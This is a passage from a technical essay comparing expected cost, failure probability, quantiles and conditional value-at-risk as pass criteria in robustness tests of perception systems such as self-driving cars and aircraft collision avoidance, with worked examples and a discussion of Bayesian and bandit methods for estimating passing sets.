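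Independence rules out most other statistics. In a test, it means that if design A is better than design B in fog, and the two have identical costs in clear weather, then A is better overall. The maximum breaks this rule. If both designs sometimes have a cost of 100 in clear weather and never more than 10 in fog, their maxima are equal even though A is better in fog.

The theorem supports expected cost if the cost is the negative of a utility. Then a 2 per cent chance of a cost of 10 is, by construction, exactly as bad as a sure cost of 0.2. The tester can use the third rule to set such costs. The tester gives "no harm" a cost of 0 and a scraped bumper a cost of 1, then asks what probability of a crash would be as bad as a sure scrape. If the answer is 1 in 10,000, a crash should have a cost of 10,000.

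Suppose the designers of B went through this exercise and decided that a 2 per cent chance of its rare failure was as bad as a certain cost of 2. They should then set the cost of that failure at 100 instead of 10. The expected cost of design B becomes 0.5ε, which stays below the threshold only until ε reaches 1. Design B now passes on a tenth of the range while design A still passes on half, so the ranking has reversed even though the statistic is still the mean.

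Few engineering costs come from an exercise like this. The driving study's safety cost rises by the same amount when the car's closest approach to another road user is 30 metres instead of 31 as when it is 0 metres instead of 1. This cost sensibly ranks closer approaches as worse, but the theorem requires more than a correct ranking.

The encyclopedia's entry on expected utility illustrates this with a person deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. Staying dry with an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry without one 10. The expected utility is 5 with the umbrella and 4 without it. If the three utilities are 4, 2 and 8 instead, the outcomes keep their order, but going without the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

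One remedy is to reshape the cost to reflect how much people dislike large losses, but Majumdar and Pavone object that this can quickly become "cost function hacking", and that careless shaping can make a robot behave irrationally. A tester who has no independent reason for choosing a particular shape can also make either of the two designs come out ahead. Suppose the tester raises every cost, and the threshold, to the same power. Design A passes on half of the range whatever the power, while Design B passes on nearly all of it at power 1, 5 per cent at power 2, and 0.25 per cent at power 3. The designs tie at a power of about 1.23, so B does better below that power and A does better above it.

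Another problem with expressing caution through the shape of the cost is that slight caution about small costs everywhere can imply absurd caution about large ones. The encyclopedia's entry on rivals describes a theorem to this effect, published by the economist Matthew Rabin in 2000. If someone maximises expected utility and would refuse, at any level of wealth, an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount at all.

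Defenders of expected cost can reply that other statistics also require arbitrary choices. Anyone who averages over the worst 5 per cent must justify choosing 5 rather than 1 or 10, and must still choose a threshold c. Majumdar and Pavone recommend a broad class of statistics that satisfy certain axioms, but they leave open how to choose one for a given application. They suggest learning it from how people judge risk in that application. A tester could ask the same people what cost to assign to a crash.

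In practice, the reply only partly answers the objection. A tail fraction is a single number that any reader of a test report can see and question, whereas a reshaped cost may involve a dozen weights and exponents that are hard to find in the code. However, a tail fraction applies the same degree of caution to every kind of harm, while a reshaped cost can apply more caution to crashes than to scratches.

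Some philosophers reject the expectation even when the utilities are right. The encyclopedia describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. One of them can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first, but cares more about having at least one. Expected utility theory can explain either preference only by giving the second cup a lower utility than the first, which seems wrong for the second drinker.

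The economist Maurice Allais described a choice that no utility function can explain. Most people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery that gives $5 million with probability 0.1, $1 million with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. In both choices, the expected utility of the option with the $5 million prize minus that of the other option is

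0.1·u₅ + 0.01·u₀ − 0.11·u₁.

The first preference requires this number to be positive and the second requires it to be negative. The philosopher Lara Buchak responds by keeping the utilities and adding a separate function that can give more weight to worse outcomes, so caution no longer has to come from the utilities.

Critics say that people who break the independence rule may make plans they later abandon, or turn down free information. These are serious faults in an agent that makes a long series of decisions, but they seem less damaging for a pass mark that an engineer sets once and applies to every system. The theorem therefore gives a good reason to use expected cost when the cost is a genuine utility, but it doesn't show that every reasonable tester must use it.

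It also partly answers the question about the passenger. A system that usually avoids crashing can still have a very high expected cost. If a crash costs 1,000,000 and the threshold is 0.5, the car passes only if it crashes on fewer than 1 input in 2 million. On this view, the passenger is worried that the cost assigned to a crash is too low.

But the sample mean is a poor estimate of the expectation of a cost like that. With 12,452 inputs, a single crash adds about 80 to the mean, so the car fails if the sample contains a crash and may well pass if it doesn't. The more accurately a cost reflects how bad a catastrophe is, the heavier its tail becomes, and the less we can learn about its expectation from a sample. The arguments from utility and from easy estimation are therefore hard to use together when safety matters most.

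### Splitting the mean by scenario

The expectation is convenient in another way. If every input belongs to one scenario type z, such as clear weather or fog, then

E[C] = Σ P(z) · E[C | z],

so the overall mean is the mean for each type, weighted by how often that type occurs. Suppose the mean cost is 0.1 in clear weather and 1.2 in fog, and 20 per cent of drives are in fog. The overall mean is 0.08 + 0.24 = 0.32, which passes at c = 0.5. In a city where 40 per cent of drives are in fog, it is 0.06 + 0.48 = 0.54, which fails. The tester can work out the second result without running the system again. A tail average doesn't split like this, because the worst 5 per cent of all drives may consist almost entirely of foggy ones.

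Schwerdtner and colleagues built a framework for testing image classifiers around this property. Following statistical decision theory, they define risk as expected loss. They store the loss for every combination of image and perturbation, then combine the stored losses using weights chosen for each deployment. They can add new scenarios later and reuse the old results. They weight by likelihood because a very damaging perturbation that can't occur in practice is less urgent to address than a milder one that occurs regularly.

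An average over several kinds of risk doesn't show which kind improved. Schwerdtner and colleagues compared 20 classifiers under sensor faults, random noise, weather and adversarial attacks (changes designed to cause mistakes). Replacing the usual training loss with guided complement entropy made the classifiers much more robust to attacks but hardly changed their robustness to the other conditions. The final score was a plain average of all the risk figures, where lower is better, so an improvement against attacks alone would lower it even if the classifier handled rain no better.

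In the weather example, the system passes with an overall mean of 0.32, although its mean in fog is more than twice the threshold. The good results in clear weather offset the bad ones in fog. The extent of this offsetting depends on whether costs can be negative. If every cost is zero or more, good results can only dilute bad ones, and Markov's inequality then limits how often high costs can occur. When the mean is below c, the probability of a cost of at least a is below c/a. With c = 0.5, fewer than 5 per cent of inputs can cost 10 or more. Design B comes as close to that limit as any design can, since its failure rate approaches 5 per cent as its mean approaches the threshold.

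This protection disappears if costs can be negative. For example, if good inputs can cost −10, more than half of all inputs could cost +10 and the mean could still be below 0.5.

Costs in the driving study can be negative, because they are relative to those of the reference system. Deglurkar and colleagues have good reason to subtract the reference cost, because an absolute cost partly measures the scene. Some scenes are hard for any driver, and in others all the traffic is far away. But subtraction also gives a car credit for doing better than the reference. In the safety results at ε = 0, the agent-avoiding planner with the split measure has a mean of −0.0263, so on average it keeps slightly further from other road users than the reference does.

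If the distances are in metres, this mean could come from a car that keeps 2.63 centimetres more distance than the reference in every scene, or from one that keeps 10 centimetres more in 99 scenes out of 100 and comes 7.27 metres closer in the remaining one. Both cars pass the safety threshold of 0.02, but the second could be far more dangerous, depending on how much room the reference leaves.

Setting negative costs to zero before averaging would distinguish the two cars. The first would then have a mean of 0, and the second would fail with a mean of about 0.073. But a car would get no credit for doing better than the reference, even where the extra distance makes it safer. The tester would also have to subtract the reference cost scene by scene.

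A tester can also publish the whole distribution of costs next to the mean. In work on quantitative risk analysis for the Hoover Institution, Paté-Cornell describes risk by the probability distribution of the outcomes, and computes the probability and consequences of each failure scenario. Publishing the distribution takes almost no extra work, because the tester already has the individual results. For design B, a chart with two bars would be enough. The chart can't replace the statistic, because defining the passing set still requires a yes or no at every ε, but it shows which outcomes the mean has combined.

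## Failure probability and quantiles

A tester who worries about rare high costs can limit how often they occur instead of limiting the average. Deglurkar and colleagues do this in the other analysis of their paper, where the whole system must satisfy

P(C > c) < α.

The designer chooses both numbers. With c = 3 metres and α = 0.01, a tracker may be more than 3 metres off on fewer than 1 input in 100. Optimisation theory calls a condition like this a chance constraint. Deglurkar and colleagues start from it to work out what one module's uncertainty estimates must be like, but a tester could equally use it to define the passing set:

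S = { ε : P[ C(f(p_ε(x))) > c ] < α }.

### One requirement, two statistics

A failure probability is the mean of costs recoded as 1 if they exceed c and 0 otherwise, so the procedure for expected cost still applies. The chance constraint P(C > c) ≤ α also limits a quantile. VaR_α is the smallest cost that at most a share α of outcomes exceed, so the constraint holds exactly when VaR_α ≤ c. Many texts call VaR_α the (1 − α)-quantile, because at least a share 1 − α of outcomes lie at or below it.

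Three of the ten tracking errors listed at the beginning exceed 3 metres, so the tracker's failure probability is 0.3. At α = 0.2 the tracker fails both the probability criterion and the quantile criterion, because 0.3 is greater than α and the quantile is 4 metres. At α = 0.3 it meets both, because its failure probability equals α and the quantile drops to 2 metres.

Design A's quantile is 0.1ε for any tail fraction α, so its passing set stays at 0.5. Design B fails on a share ε/200 of inputs, so at α = 0.05 its quantile is 0 over the whole range of ε, and its passing set is 1.0. At α = 0.01 the quantile is 0 only up to ε = 2, and the passing set is 0.2. Design B is therefore twice as robust as design A at α = 0.05 but less than half as robust at α = 0.01.

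### Choosing a curve to model

The failure probability and the quantile give the same passing set, but they are different functions of ε, and a surrogate may fit one much better than the other. At α = 0.01, design B's quantile jumps from 0 to 10 at ε = 2, while its failure probability is the straight line ε/200. Suppose a tester has exact results only at ε = 1 and ε = 3 and joins them with a straight line. The line through the quantiles runs from 0 to 10 and crosses the threshold of 0.5 at ε = 1.1, so the tester underestimates the size of the passing set by almost half. The line through the failure probabilities runs from 0.005 to 0.015 and crosses 0.01 at ε = 2, the correct boundary.

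The reverse is true for design A. Its quantile is linear in ε, but its probability of a cost above 0.5 jumps from 0 to 1 at ε = 5. Linear interpolation between exact results at ε = 4 and ε = 6 gives the correct ε = 5 for where the quantile reaches 0.5, but gives ε = 4.02 instead of 5 for where the probability reaches 0.01. A Gaussian process with a smooth kernel also interpolates poorly across jumps.

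Sampling error makes a jump in the quantile worse. If the tester runs design B on 1,000 inputs at ε = 2, the sample quantile is either 0, with probability about 0.58, or 10, with probability about 0.42, so a Gaussian describes its error poorly. The share of failures in the same sample has an expected value of 0.01 and a standard error of 0.003.

*Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (Embrechts, Schied and Wang, 2018) gives the general condition for quantiles. A small change in the distribution of costs has only a small effect on the α-quantile if and only if the same is true of a small change in α. This fails when the costs have a gap at level α, as they often will for a system that either works or crashes. The tester already has all the individual costs, so computing both curves and modeling the smoother one takes no extra runs.

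### Searching for acceptable perception errors

Katz and colleagues used a limit on failure probability to set requirements for perception systems, which turn sensor data into an estimate of a machine's surroundings. They searched for every combination of performance characteristics, such as detection rate and field of view, that keeps the complete system's failure probability below the limit. These characteristics correspond to ε. They used a simulator to check whether the system fails.

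Their running example is a pendulum that a controller keeps upright using a camera. The perception system makes random errors in the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, and the two components of ε are the standard deviations of these errors. A simulation counts as a failure if the pendulum ever leans 45 degrees or more from the vertical, and the limit on the failure probability is 0.1. To know the right answer in advance, Katz and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations at each point of a 21 × 21 grid, or 4.41 million in total.

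The baseline is the Gaussian-process procedure with MILE as the acquisition function and a confidence level of 95 per cent. It found most of the safe set after 5,000 simulations and wrongly included no points. Its weakness is that each step runs a fixed number of simulations at one ε. If the true failure probability is 0.1, the share of failures in 100 simulations has a standard error of 0.03. Without information from neighbouring points, a point would pass only if about 5 or fewer of its 100 simulations failed. With 5,000 simulations per step, a point could pass with an observed failure rate of up to 9.3 per cent, but each test would take 50 times as long. In the experiments, the version with 100 simulations per step left out many safe points near the border, and the version with 5,000 was far less efficient.

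An alternative is to choose which grid point to simulate next after every simulation. Katz and colleagues treat each grid point as an arm of a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. If every failure probability was equally likely beforehand, then after k failures and m successes at a point, its failure probability has a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + m. Unlike a Gaussian, this distribution gives no weight to values below 0 or above 1.

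A point enters the safe set once 95 per cent of its beta distribution lies below 0.1. This takes 28 simulations if none of them fail and 45 if one does. The algorithm favours points that are probably safe or that it has rarely tested, and it stops testing a point once it has included it. That saves simulations, but a point included by luck can stay in the set permanently. A point with a true failure probability of 0.12 has about a 3 per cent chance of having no failures in its first 28 simulations.

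This bandit estimates each point's failure probability only from tests at that point, even though neighbouring points usually have similar failure probabilities. Katz and colleagues therefore combine the two methods in what they call smoothing bandits. They keep the beta distributions but add neighbours' successes and failures to each point's counts, weighted by a kernel that decreases with distance. If a point has had 10 simulations and two neighbours with a weight of 0.5 have had 20 each, all without a failure, the point's smoothed count is 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 successes, which is enough to include it. Far from any test, the counts shrink towards zero and the distribution becomes uniform again.

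Smoothing bandits found most of the pendulum's safe set after 500 simulations, about 0.01 per cent of the 4.41 million. After 2,000, they had wrongly included two points.

If the kernel is too wide and the failure probability rises steeply between two neighbours, successes on the safe side will make the unsafe side look safer than it is. To reduce this risk, Katz and colleagues estimate a separate kernel width for each point by checking how well its neighbours' results predict its own. The estimated widths were smaller where the failure probability changed quickly.

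Katz and colleagues also applied the methods to a system that uses cameras to avoid other aircraft. ε has three components: the horizontal field of view and two numbers that describe how the chance of detection falls with distance. A failure is a near mid-air collision, and the limit is 0.3. On both problems, with five trials of each method, smoothing bandits with estimated widths needed the fewest simulations while meeting the 95 per cent target for correct inclusions. The comparison gave the Gaussian process an advantage, because its kernel width was chosen by a grid search that would generally be intractable on a larger problem.

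Failures are common at limits of 0.1 and 0.3. At a limit of one in a million, the required number of simulations without a failure would rise from 28 to about 3 million, so rare failures need other sampling methods.

### Modelling the cost of each input

These methods model the share of failures as a function of ε alone, without recording which inputs caused them. If a few numbers can describe each input x, a tester can instead fit one Gaussian process to the cost as a function of both ε and x. Averaging over x then gives the failure probability at any ε.

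Iwazaki, Inatsu and Takeuchi (2019), in *Bayesian Experimental Design for Finding Reliable Level Set under Input Uncertainty*, apply a similar approach to factory machines. An operator chooses a setting, but the actual conditions s vary around it. The aim is to find every setting at which the machine's output stays below a limit h with high probability, such as 0.95. They consider a Gaussian process inappropriate for modelling this probability, so they fit one to the output instead. At each s, the model gives a probability Φ((h − μ(s))/σ(s)) that the output is below h, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Averaging this probability over the distribution of s around a setting gives that setting's expected reliability.

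They then put an interval around the expected reliability using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how far any random quantity is likely to be from its mean. The interval is very conservative because it allows for the model's errors at different s all occurring together. If the model gives a probability of 0.98 at every s, the lower end of the interval is 0.98 − 3 × 0.14 = 0.56, using the multiplier of 3 from their experiments. For the lower end to reach 0.95, the model would have to give about 0.9997 at every s.

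Iwazaki and colleagues also prove that, with a chosen probability, every setting is correctly classified to within a small margin when the search ends. The multiplier in this theorem grows with the number of settings. For one of their test problems, with 1,800 settings, a 95 per cent guarantee would need a multiplier of about 190. The experiments used a multiplier of 3 and a margin of zero, so they support the method in practice, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

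In a test on power plant data with four uncertain inputs and 2,000 candidate settings, the share of included settings that were truly reliable approached 1. This did not happen with ordinary level-set methods, which check only whether the output at the nominal setting is below the limit. A setting can pass that check and still exceed the limit when conditions drift slightly.

Quantile set inversion is even closer to a robustness test. *Bayesian Active Learning of (small) Quantile Sets through Expected Estimator Modification* (Ait Abdelmalek-Lomenech, Bect and Vazquez, 2025) defines the quantile set as all values of the controlled variables at which the output falls in a failure region with probability at most α. If the controlled variables are ε and the uncertain ones are x, this is the passing set under a chance constraint.

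A joint model lets the tester choose both ε and x for the next run, but many of the possible runs would be wasted. If 40 per cent of inputs clearly fail at some ε, a 5 per cent limit is already exceeded there, whether or not a few doubtful inputs also fail. An earlier method, from *Bayesian sequential design of computer experiments for quantile set inversion* (2022), chooses the run expected to leave the fewest values of ε misclassified. This needs many random simulations of the Gaussian process, and doubling the number of grid points makes each evaluation of the criterion take about eight times as long.

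The 2025 method replaces this with a simpler criterion, which is how much a run at a given point is expected to change the estimated set. It counts values of ε that leave the set as well as those that enter it, whereas MILE counts only enlargement. Doubling the grid now makes the calculation take about four times as long. The rule isn't safe for every problem. Ait Abdelmalek-Lomenech and colleagues give an example in which the same constant can be measured at two places, one noisier than the other. The rule always picks the noisier place, because a noisier measurement changes the estimate more.

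They tested the method on a compressor rotor with 13 design variables and 5 manufacturing uncertainties. The set of acceptable designs filled about one hundred-millionth of the design space, and α was 0.05. After 90 initial evaluations, the method needed another 90 to 140 to find the set. In most of the 100 runs, the misclassified volume was at most 30 per cent of the true set's volume. The "simulator" was itself a Gaussian process fitted to the real one, which suits a method that assumes a Gaussian process. There is no proof that the method converges, and very small values of α are left to future work. The experiments represent the uncertain inputs by 512 points, so α = 0.001 would correspond to about half a point.

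*Value-at-Risk Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Nguyen, Dai and colleagues, 2021) shows how to get error bars for the quantile itself from a joint model. The paper maximises a reward, so this example adapts its result to costs. Suppose ε is fixed, α is 0.2, and there are five equally likely inputs. The model's intervals for their costs are 0–1, 1–2, 2–5, 3–4 and 6–12. At most one of the five costs may exceed the quantile, so the quantile is the second-highest cost. The second-highest lower end is 3 and the second-highest upper end is 5, so the quantile lies between 3 and 5 if all the intervals are right. This ε would pass with a threshold above 5.

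Nguyen and colleagues narrow this range by testing an input whose interval contains the range, which here is the input at 2–5. If a test showed that its cost was at most 2.5, the range would shrink to 3–4. Although the input at 6–12 has the highest cost and the model is least certain about it, testing it would not help, because its cost is above the quantile wherever it falls in that interval.

Joint models have a serious limitation for systems that work from camera images. Ait Abdelmalek-Lomenech and colleagues tested their method on examples with one to five uncertain inputs, while an image has a great many pixels. A tester could describe each landing by a few numbers, such as the height of the sun and the distance to the vehicle, but those numbers won't explain every failure. When outputs still vary after the listed inputs are fixed, the method models the expected output, so the quantile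 it finds is the quantile of an average.

Suppose the numbers that describe a landing don't help predict when design B fails. The expected cost is then 0.05ε for every landing, and so is its quantile. At α = 0.01, the method would give design B a passing set of size 1.0, when the correct size is 0.2. The tester would unintentionally be using the expected cost again.

Nguyen and colleagues mention another approach, by Torossian and others, for cases where nobody observes the random inputs. It replaces the model's Gaussian error with an asymmetric Laplace distribution. This approach seems a better match for tests on images.

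### Blindness to severity

The main objection to failure probabilities and quantiles is that they ignore how bad the failures are. Suppose design B's rare failure costs 1,000 instead of 10. Its expected cost becomes 5ε, which reaches the threshold of 0.5 at ε = 0.1.

| Design | Mean | Quantile, α = 0.05 | Quantile, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, failure costs 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
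| B, failure costs 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The passing set shrinks a hundredfold under the mean and stays the same under either quantile. A tester who used α = 0.05 would still prefer design B to design A even if B's failures became a hundred times as harmful.

This insensitivity is useful when people can't agree on what cost to assign to a crash. Under the mean, design B's result depends almost entirely on whether they choose 10 or 1,000. Under a quantile, they need to agree only that a crash costs more than 0.5. But they can then account for the seriousness of a crash only through α, and the same α applies to every cost above the limit. An allowance of 1 input in 100 that may be sensible for scratches would also apply to collisions, where it is far too lenient.

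A tester can partly address this by setting several limits, for example P(C > 0.5) < 0.05 and P(C > 100) < 0.001. If design B's failures cost 10, the extra limit has no effect and the passing set remains 1.0. If they cost 1,000, the passing set ends at ε = 0.2 and its size is 0.02. Using several limits seems better than using one because people can discuss each allowance, such as "at most one collision in a thousand". These limits still don't distinguish a cost of 101 from a cost of 1,000,000, and the strictest ones need the most tests.

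### Designing to the quantile

The objection becomes stronger when designers know which statistic the tester will use. Embrechts and colleagues study this in finance, where regulators limit value-at-risk, a quantile of the loss, and investors choose their positions accordingly. An investor who minimises a quantile does best by concentrating all large losses in an event just rare enough not to affect it. If the event turns out to be slightly more likely than the investor's model predicted, the quantile jumps to the level of those losses.

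In their solution for insurance, a policyholder with a fixed budget wants to minimise the 99 per cent quantile of uninsured losses, and the insurer charges in proportion to the expected payout. The best policy pays for everything above a deductible, except in the worst 1 per cent of cases, when it pays nothing. Dropping cover for the largest losses saves money that the policyholder can spend on a lower deductible. This reduces the quantile, but the policy no longer covers the losses for which most people buy insurance.

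Embrechts and colleagues prove that this fragility is general. Under mild conditions, minimising a quantile always produces an uninsured loss, or its equivalent in other problems, that jumps at that quantile. Allowing only continuous solutions helps little, because the best of them closely approximate the jump. In a numerical example, they optimised one position for the 99 per cent quantile and another for the average of the worst 2.5 per cent of losses. When large losses were slightly more likely than the model assumed, the first position's quantile was substantially higher than predicted, while the second position's tail average hardly changed.

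A similar problem could arise in a robustness test. Suppose engineers tune a system until, at some ε, its cost is 1,000 on 0.9 per cent of inputs and 0 on the rest. At α = 0.01 its quantile is 0. If those inputs are a fifth more common in use than in the test data, their share rises to 1.08 per cent and the quantile jumps to 1,000. The mean rises only from 9 to 10.8, and a test based on the mean would already have failed the system on the test data.

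Engineers can't usually shape a system's costs as freely as an investor can choose a portfolio, so the theorem doesn't transfer directly. It also doesn't apply to a tester who measures a finished system once. In that case, a few extreme costs don't disturb a quantile, which is why some earlier authors in finance considered it robust. The risk arises when engineers repeatedly adjust a system to pass the same test, or try many designs and keep the one with the best score. The tester can catch the system in the example by also checking the quantile at α = 0.005, which is 1,000, but engineers who know about the second check can tune the system to pass both.

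## Conditional value-at-risk: the average of the worst cases

Engineers can tune a system to pass any few quantile checks, but they can't pass at every small α without removing the high costs. CVaR_α takes account of all those quantiles at once. Majumdar and Pavone define it as the average of VaR_τ over every τ between 0 and α:

CVaR_α = (1/α) · ∫₀^α VaR_τ dτ.

The tuned system that costs 1,000 on 0.9 per cent of inputs has a quantile of 1,000 for τ below 0.009 and 0 for τ from 0.009 to 0.01. Its CVaR at α = 0.01 is the average of these quantiles, which is 900. If the costly inputs become a fifth more common, CVaR rises only to 1,000.

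### Finding the tail by minimisation

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, given earlier for a list of costs, also works for any random cost C with a finite mean:

CVaR_α = the minimum over t of { t + E[max(C − t, 0)]/α }.

The variable t can be read as a deposit that the system's owner pays in advance. The owner then pays a further 1/α for every unit by which the cost exceeds t, which is 5 per unit at α = 0.2. For the ten tracking errors used earlier (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4, 6 and 10 metres), the expected total payment depends on the deposit as follows.

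| Deposit t | Average excess over t | t + excess/0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 8 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 8 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

Raising t slightly costs the owner the amount of the increase and saves that amount multiplied by 1/α and by the share of costs above t. The total therefore falls as long as more than a share α of the costs lie above t, so the best t is a quantile. When t is between 4 and 6, exactly two of the ten costs lie above it, so the total stays at 8, the average of 6 and 10.

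### The two designs, and a new threshold

Design B costs 10 on a share ε/200 of inputs. While that share is below α, the tail contains every failure and some zeros, so

CVaR_α = 10 · (ε/200)/α = ε/(20α).

This is below 0.5 until ε reaches 10α, and the passing set has size α. Design A costs the same on every input, so its passing set stays at 0.5.

| Tail fraction α | A | B, failure costs 10 | B, failure costs 1,000 |
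|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The designs tie at α = 0.5, and A has the larger passing set at any smaller α. At α = 0.05, B's set is a tenth the size of A's under CVaR, whereas it was twice the size of A's under the quantile. CVaR also depends on how bad the failures are, so B's set shrinks a hundredfold when they cost a hundred times as much, as it did under the mean.

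These sets are small partly because c is still 0.5. CVaR averages only the worst costs, so it is never below the mean, and switching from the mean to CVaR with the same c can shrink a passing set but never enlarge it. In the runway study, three of the four trackers had a mean position error above the threshold of 0.39 on unaltered images, so they would also fail on those images under CVaR at every α.

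A tester who changes the statistic therefore has to choose the threshold c again. If costs can't be negative, CVaR is at most the mean divided by α, because the tail's total can't exceed the total of all costs. With an old threshold of 0.5 and α = 0.05, the new one should lie between 0.5 and 10. At 10, the new test excludes no system that passed the old one.

In this example, the choice of c hardly affects the comparison. Design A passes up to ε = 10c and B up to 20αc, so unless either passes on the whole range, B's set is 2α times the size of A's for any c. With real systems, whose cost curves may cross, c can change the ranking too. The best way to choose c is probably by what it means in practice. For example, a pilot could judge the requirement "In the worst twentieth of landings, the average position error stays below 3 metres."

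### Six requirements for a measure of risk

Majumdar and Pavone propose six rules for how their imagined certification agency should set a robot owner's deposit.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A robot that costs at least as much as another in every outcome needs at least as large a deposit |
| Translation invariance | A certain extra charge raises the deposit by exactly that charge |
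| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit |
| Subadditivity | Two robots together need at most the sum of their separate deposits |
| Comonotone additivity | If two robots' costs rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals that sum |
| Law invariance | Robots with the same distribution of costs need the same deposit |

In finance, a statistic is coherent if it satisfies the first four. The quantile violates only subadditivity. Suppose α is 0.05 and two robots each have an independent 4 per cent chance of causing damage of 100. Each robot alone has a quantile of 0. Together they have a 7.84 per cent chance of at least one accident, so their joint quantile is 100. An agency that used quantiles would require nothing from two separate owners but 100 from one owner of both robots.

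Each robot's CVaR over its worst 5 per cent of outcomes is 4/0.05 = 80, so the two separate values add up to 160. For both robots together, the worst 5 per cent consists of 0.16 per cent with two accidents and 4.84 per cent with one, which gives an average cost of 103.2. The joint value is lower than 160 because the two robots rarely fail together.

CVaR is subadditive in general. Over the worst share α of the joint outcomes, each robot's average cost is at most the average over its own worst share α. Adding these two bounds shows that the CVaR of the total cost is at most the sum of the robots' CVaRs. The two are equal if the costs rise and fall together, because the same outcomes are then worst for both robots. The other four axioms hold because CVaR averages a fixed share of the costs. The mean and the maximum also satisfy all six, because they are the two extremes of CVaR. Majumdar and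 Pavone also cite a theorem that any statistic satisfying all six is a weighted average of CVaRs at different tail fractions.

Some plausible statistics fail much more basic requirements than subadditivity. Adding the variance to the mean is a popular way to penalise unreliable robots. In one of the paper's examples, a controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four equally likely conditions, and another has 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, against 3.4375 for the second, where lower is better. The second scores better because its higher cost in the first condition makes its costs less spread out.

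The axioms assume that costs are sums of money, and according to the paper, subadditivity may not make sense for every robot. A humanoid may have one cost for leaning and another for looking away from its target, but it can't perform the two tasks separately, so we can't compare a deposit covering both costs with separate deposits for each.

In a robustness test, a car's relative cost is its cost minus the reference system's. Because CVaR is subadditive, the CVaR of this difference is at least the car's CVaR minus the reference's. Subtracting costs scene by scene and then taking the CVaR therefore never makes a car look better than subtracting the two CVaRs. CVaR also separates the two invented cars with a mean safety cost of −0.0263. The consistent car's CVaR is also −0.0263, while the car that comes much closer in 1 scene out of 100 has a CVaR of 1.37 at α = 0.05, far above the threshold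 of 0.02.

### Mixed conditions and the banks' backtests

Majumdar and Pavone report that bank regulators made the same switch in 2014, when the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision changed its guidelines for market risk from value-at-risk to CVaR, which banks call expected shortfall. CVaR takes into account how large the worst losses are, but it also has a property that quantiles don't have.

Half of a car's drives are in clear weather, where the cost is 10 on 1 per cent of drives and 0 on the rest. The other half are in fog, where the cost is always 2. At α = 0.05, CVaR is 2 in each kind of weather. But the worst 5 per cent of all drives consists of 0.5 per cent with a cost of 10 and 4.5 per cent with a cost of 2, so the overall CVaR is 2.8. With a limit of c = 2.5, the car passes in each kind of weather and fails overall. This can't happen with a mean or a failure probability, because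 if either is within a limit in every condition, it is also within that limit for the mixture. Majumdar and Pavone describe a planning problem with the same fault, in which a robot rejects a plan now although the plan will be acceptable at the next step whatever happens.

The same property has led to a dispute over whether expected shortfall can be backtested, or checked against later losses. A quantile is easy to check. If a bank forecasts its 1 per cent quantile correctly for 1,000 days, losses should exceed it on about 10 of them. For many statistics, forecasters can also be ranked by a scoring rule that gives the correct forecast the best average score. Squared error does this for the mean.

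No such rule exists for CVaR, as the car example shows. If one did, a forecast of 2 would get the best expected score in clear weather and in fog, and therefore also on the mixture, where the correct value is 2.8. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting drew attention to this problem in 2011, and some critics concluded that regulators couldn't backtest expected shortfall. Others replied that ranking forecasters is a different task from checking one forecast, and that a quantile and a CVaR can be scored as a pair. The Basel Committee's 2019 market-risk standard bases capital on expected shortfall but still backtests banks' models by counting losses beyond a quantile.

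The objection seems less serious for a pass mark. A developer can publish a value t along with the claimed CVaR. An auditor then computes t + max(C − t, 0)/α for each new run and checks that the average is at most the claimed CVaR. By the minimisation formula, the mean of this quantity is never below the true CVaR, so a system that passes the check also meets the claim, apart from sampling error.

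### Estimating the tail average at one ε

For conditional value-at-risk, the average of the αN largest costs replaces the sample mean at each ε in the procedure of Deglurkar and colleagues. With α = 0.05, the estimate for the driving study's 12,452 data points is the average of about the 623 largest costs. For the runway study's 15 landings, αN is 0.75, so the estimate is the largest cost.

Cakmak, Astudillo and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Optimization of Risk Measures*, warn that estimates of a risk measure from few samples are typically biased, and that ordinary Gaussian-process regression doesn't allow for this. The minimisation formula shows that the CVaR estimate is too low on average. On any sample, the estimate is the lowest value over all t, so it is at most the value at the true best t, which is right on average. The passing set will therefore tend to be too large. For design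 B at ε = 4 and α = 0.05, the true CVaR is 4. A sample of 15 inputs gives an estimate of 0 with probability 0.74 and 10 otherwise, for an average of 2.6. With 100 inputs the average is about 3.96, so the bias is almost gone, but the standard deviation is still about 2.8. Testing more values of ε doesn't remove the bias, because the estimates at every ε are biased in the same direction.

The noise also varies with ε. The standard error of the estimate is roughly the standard deviation of max(C − t, 0), divided by α√N. With 1,000 inputs, it is 0.32 for design B at ε = 0.5, where the passing set ends, and 1.24 at ε = 8. For design A it is zero at every ε. A surrogate that assumes a constant error would overestimate it at some values of ε and underestimate it at others. Giving each point its own error helps, but the tester has to estimate that error from the same few tail costs. At ε = 0.5, about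 8 per cent of samples of 1,000 contain no failures, and both the estimate and its estimated error are then zero.

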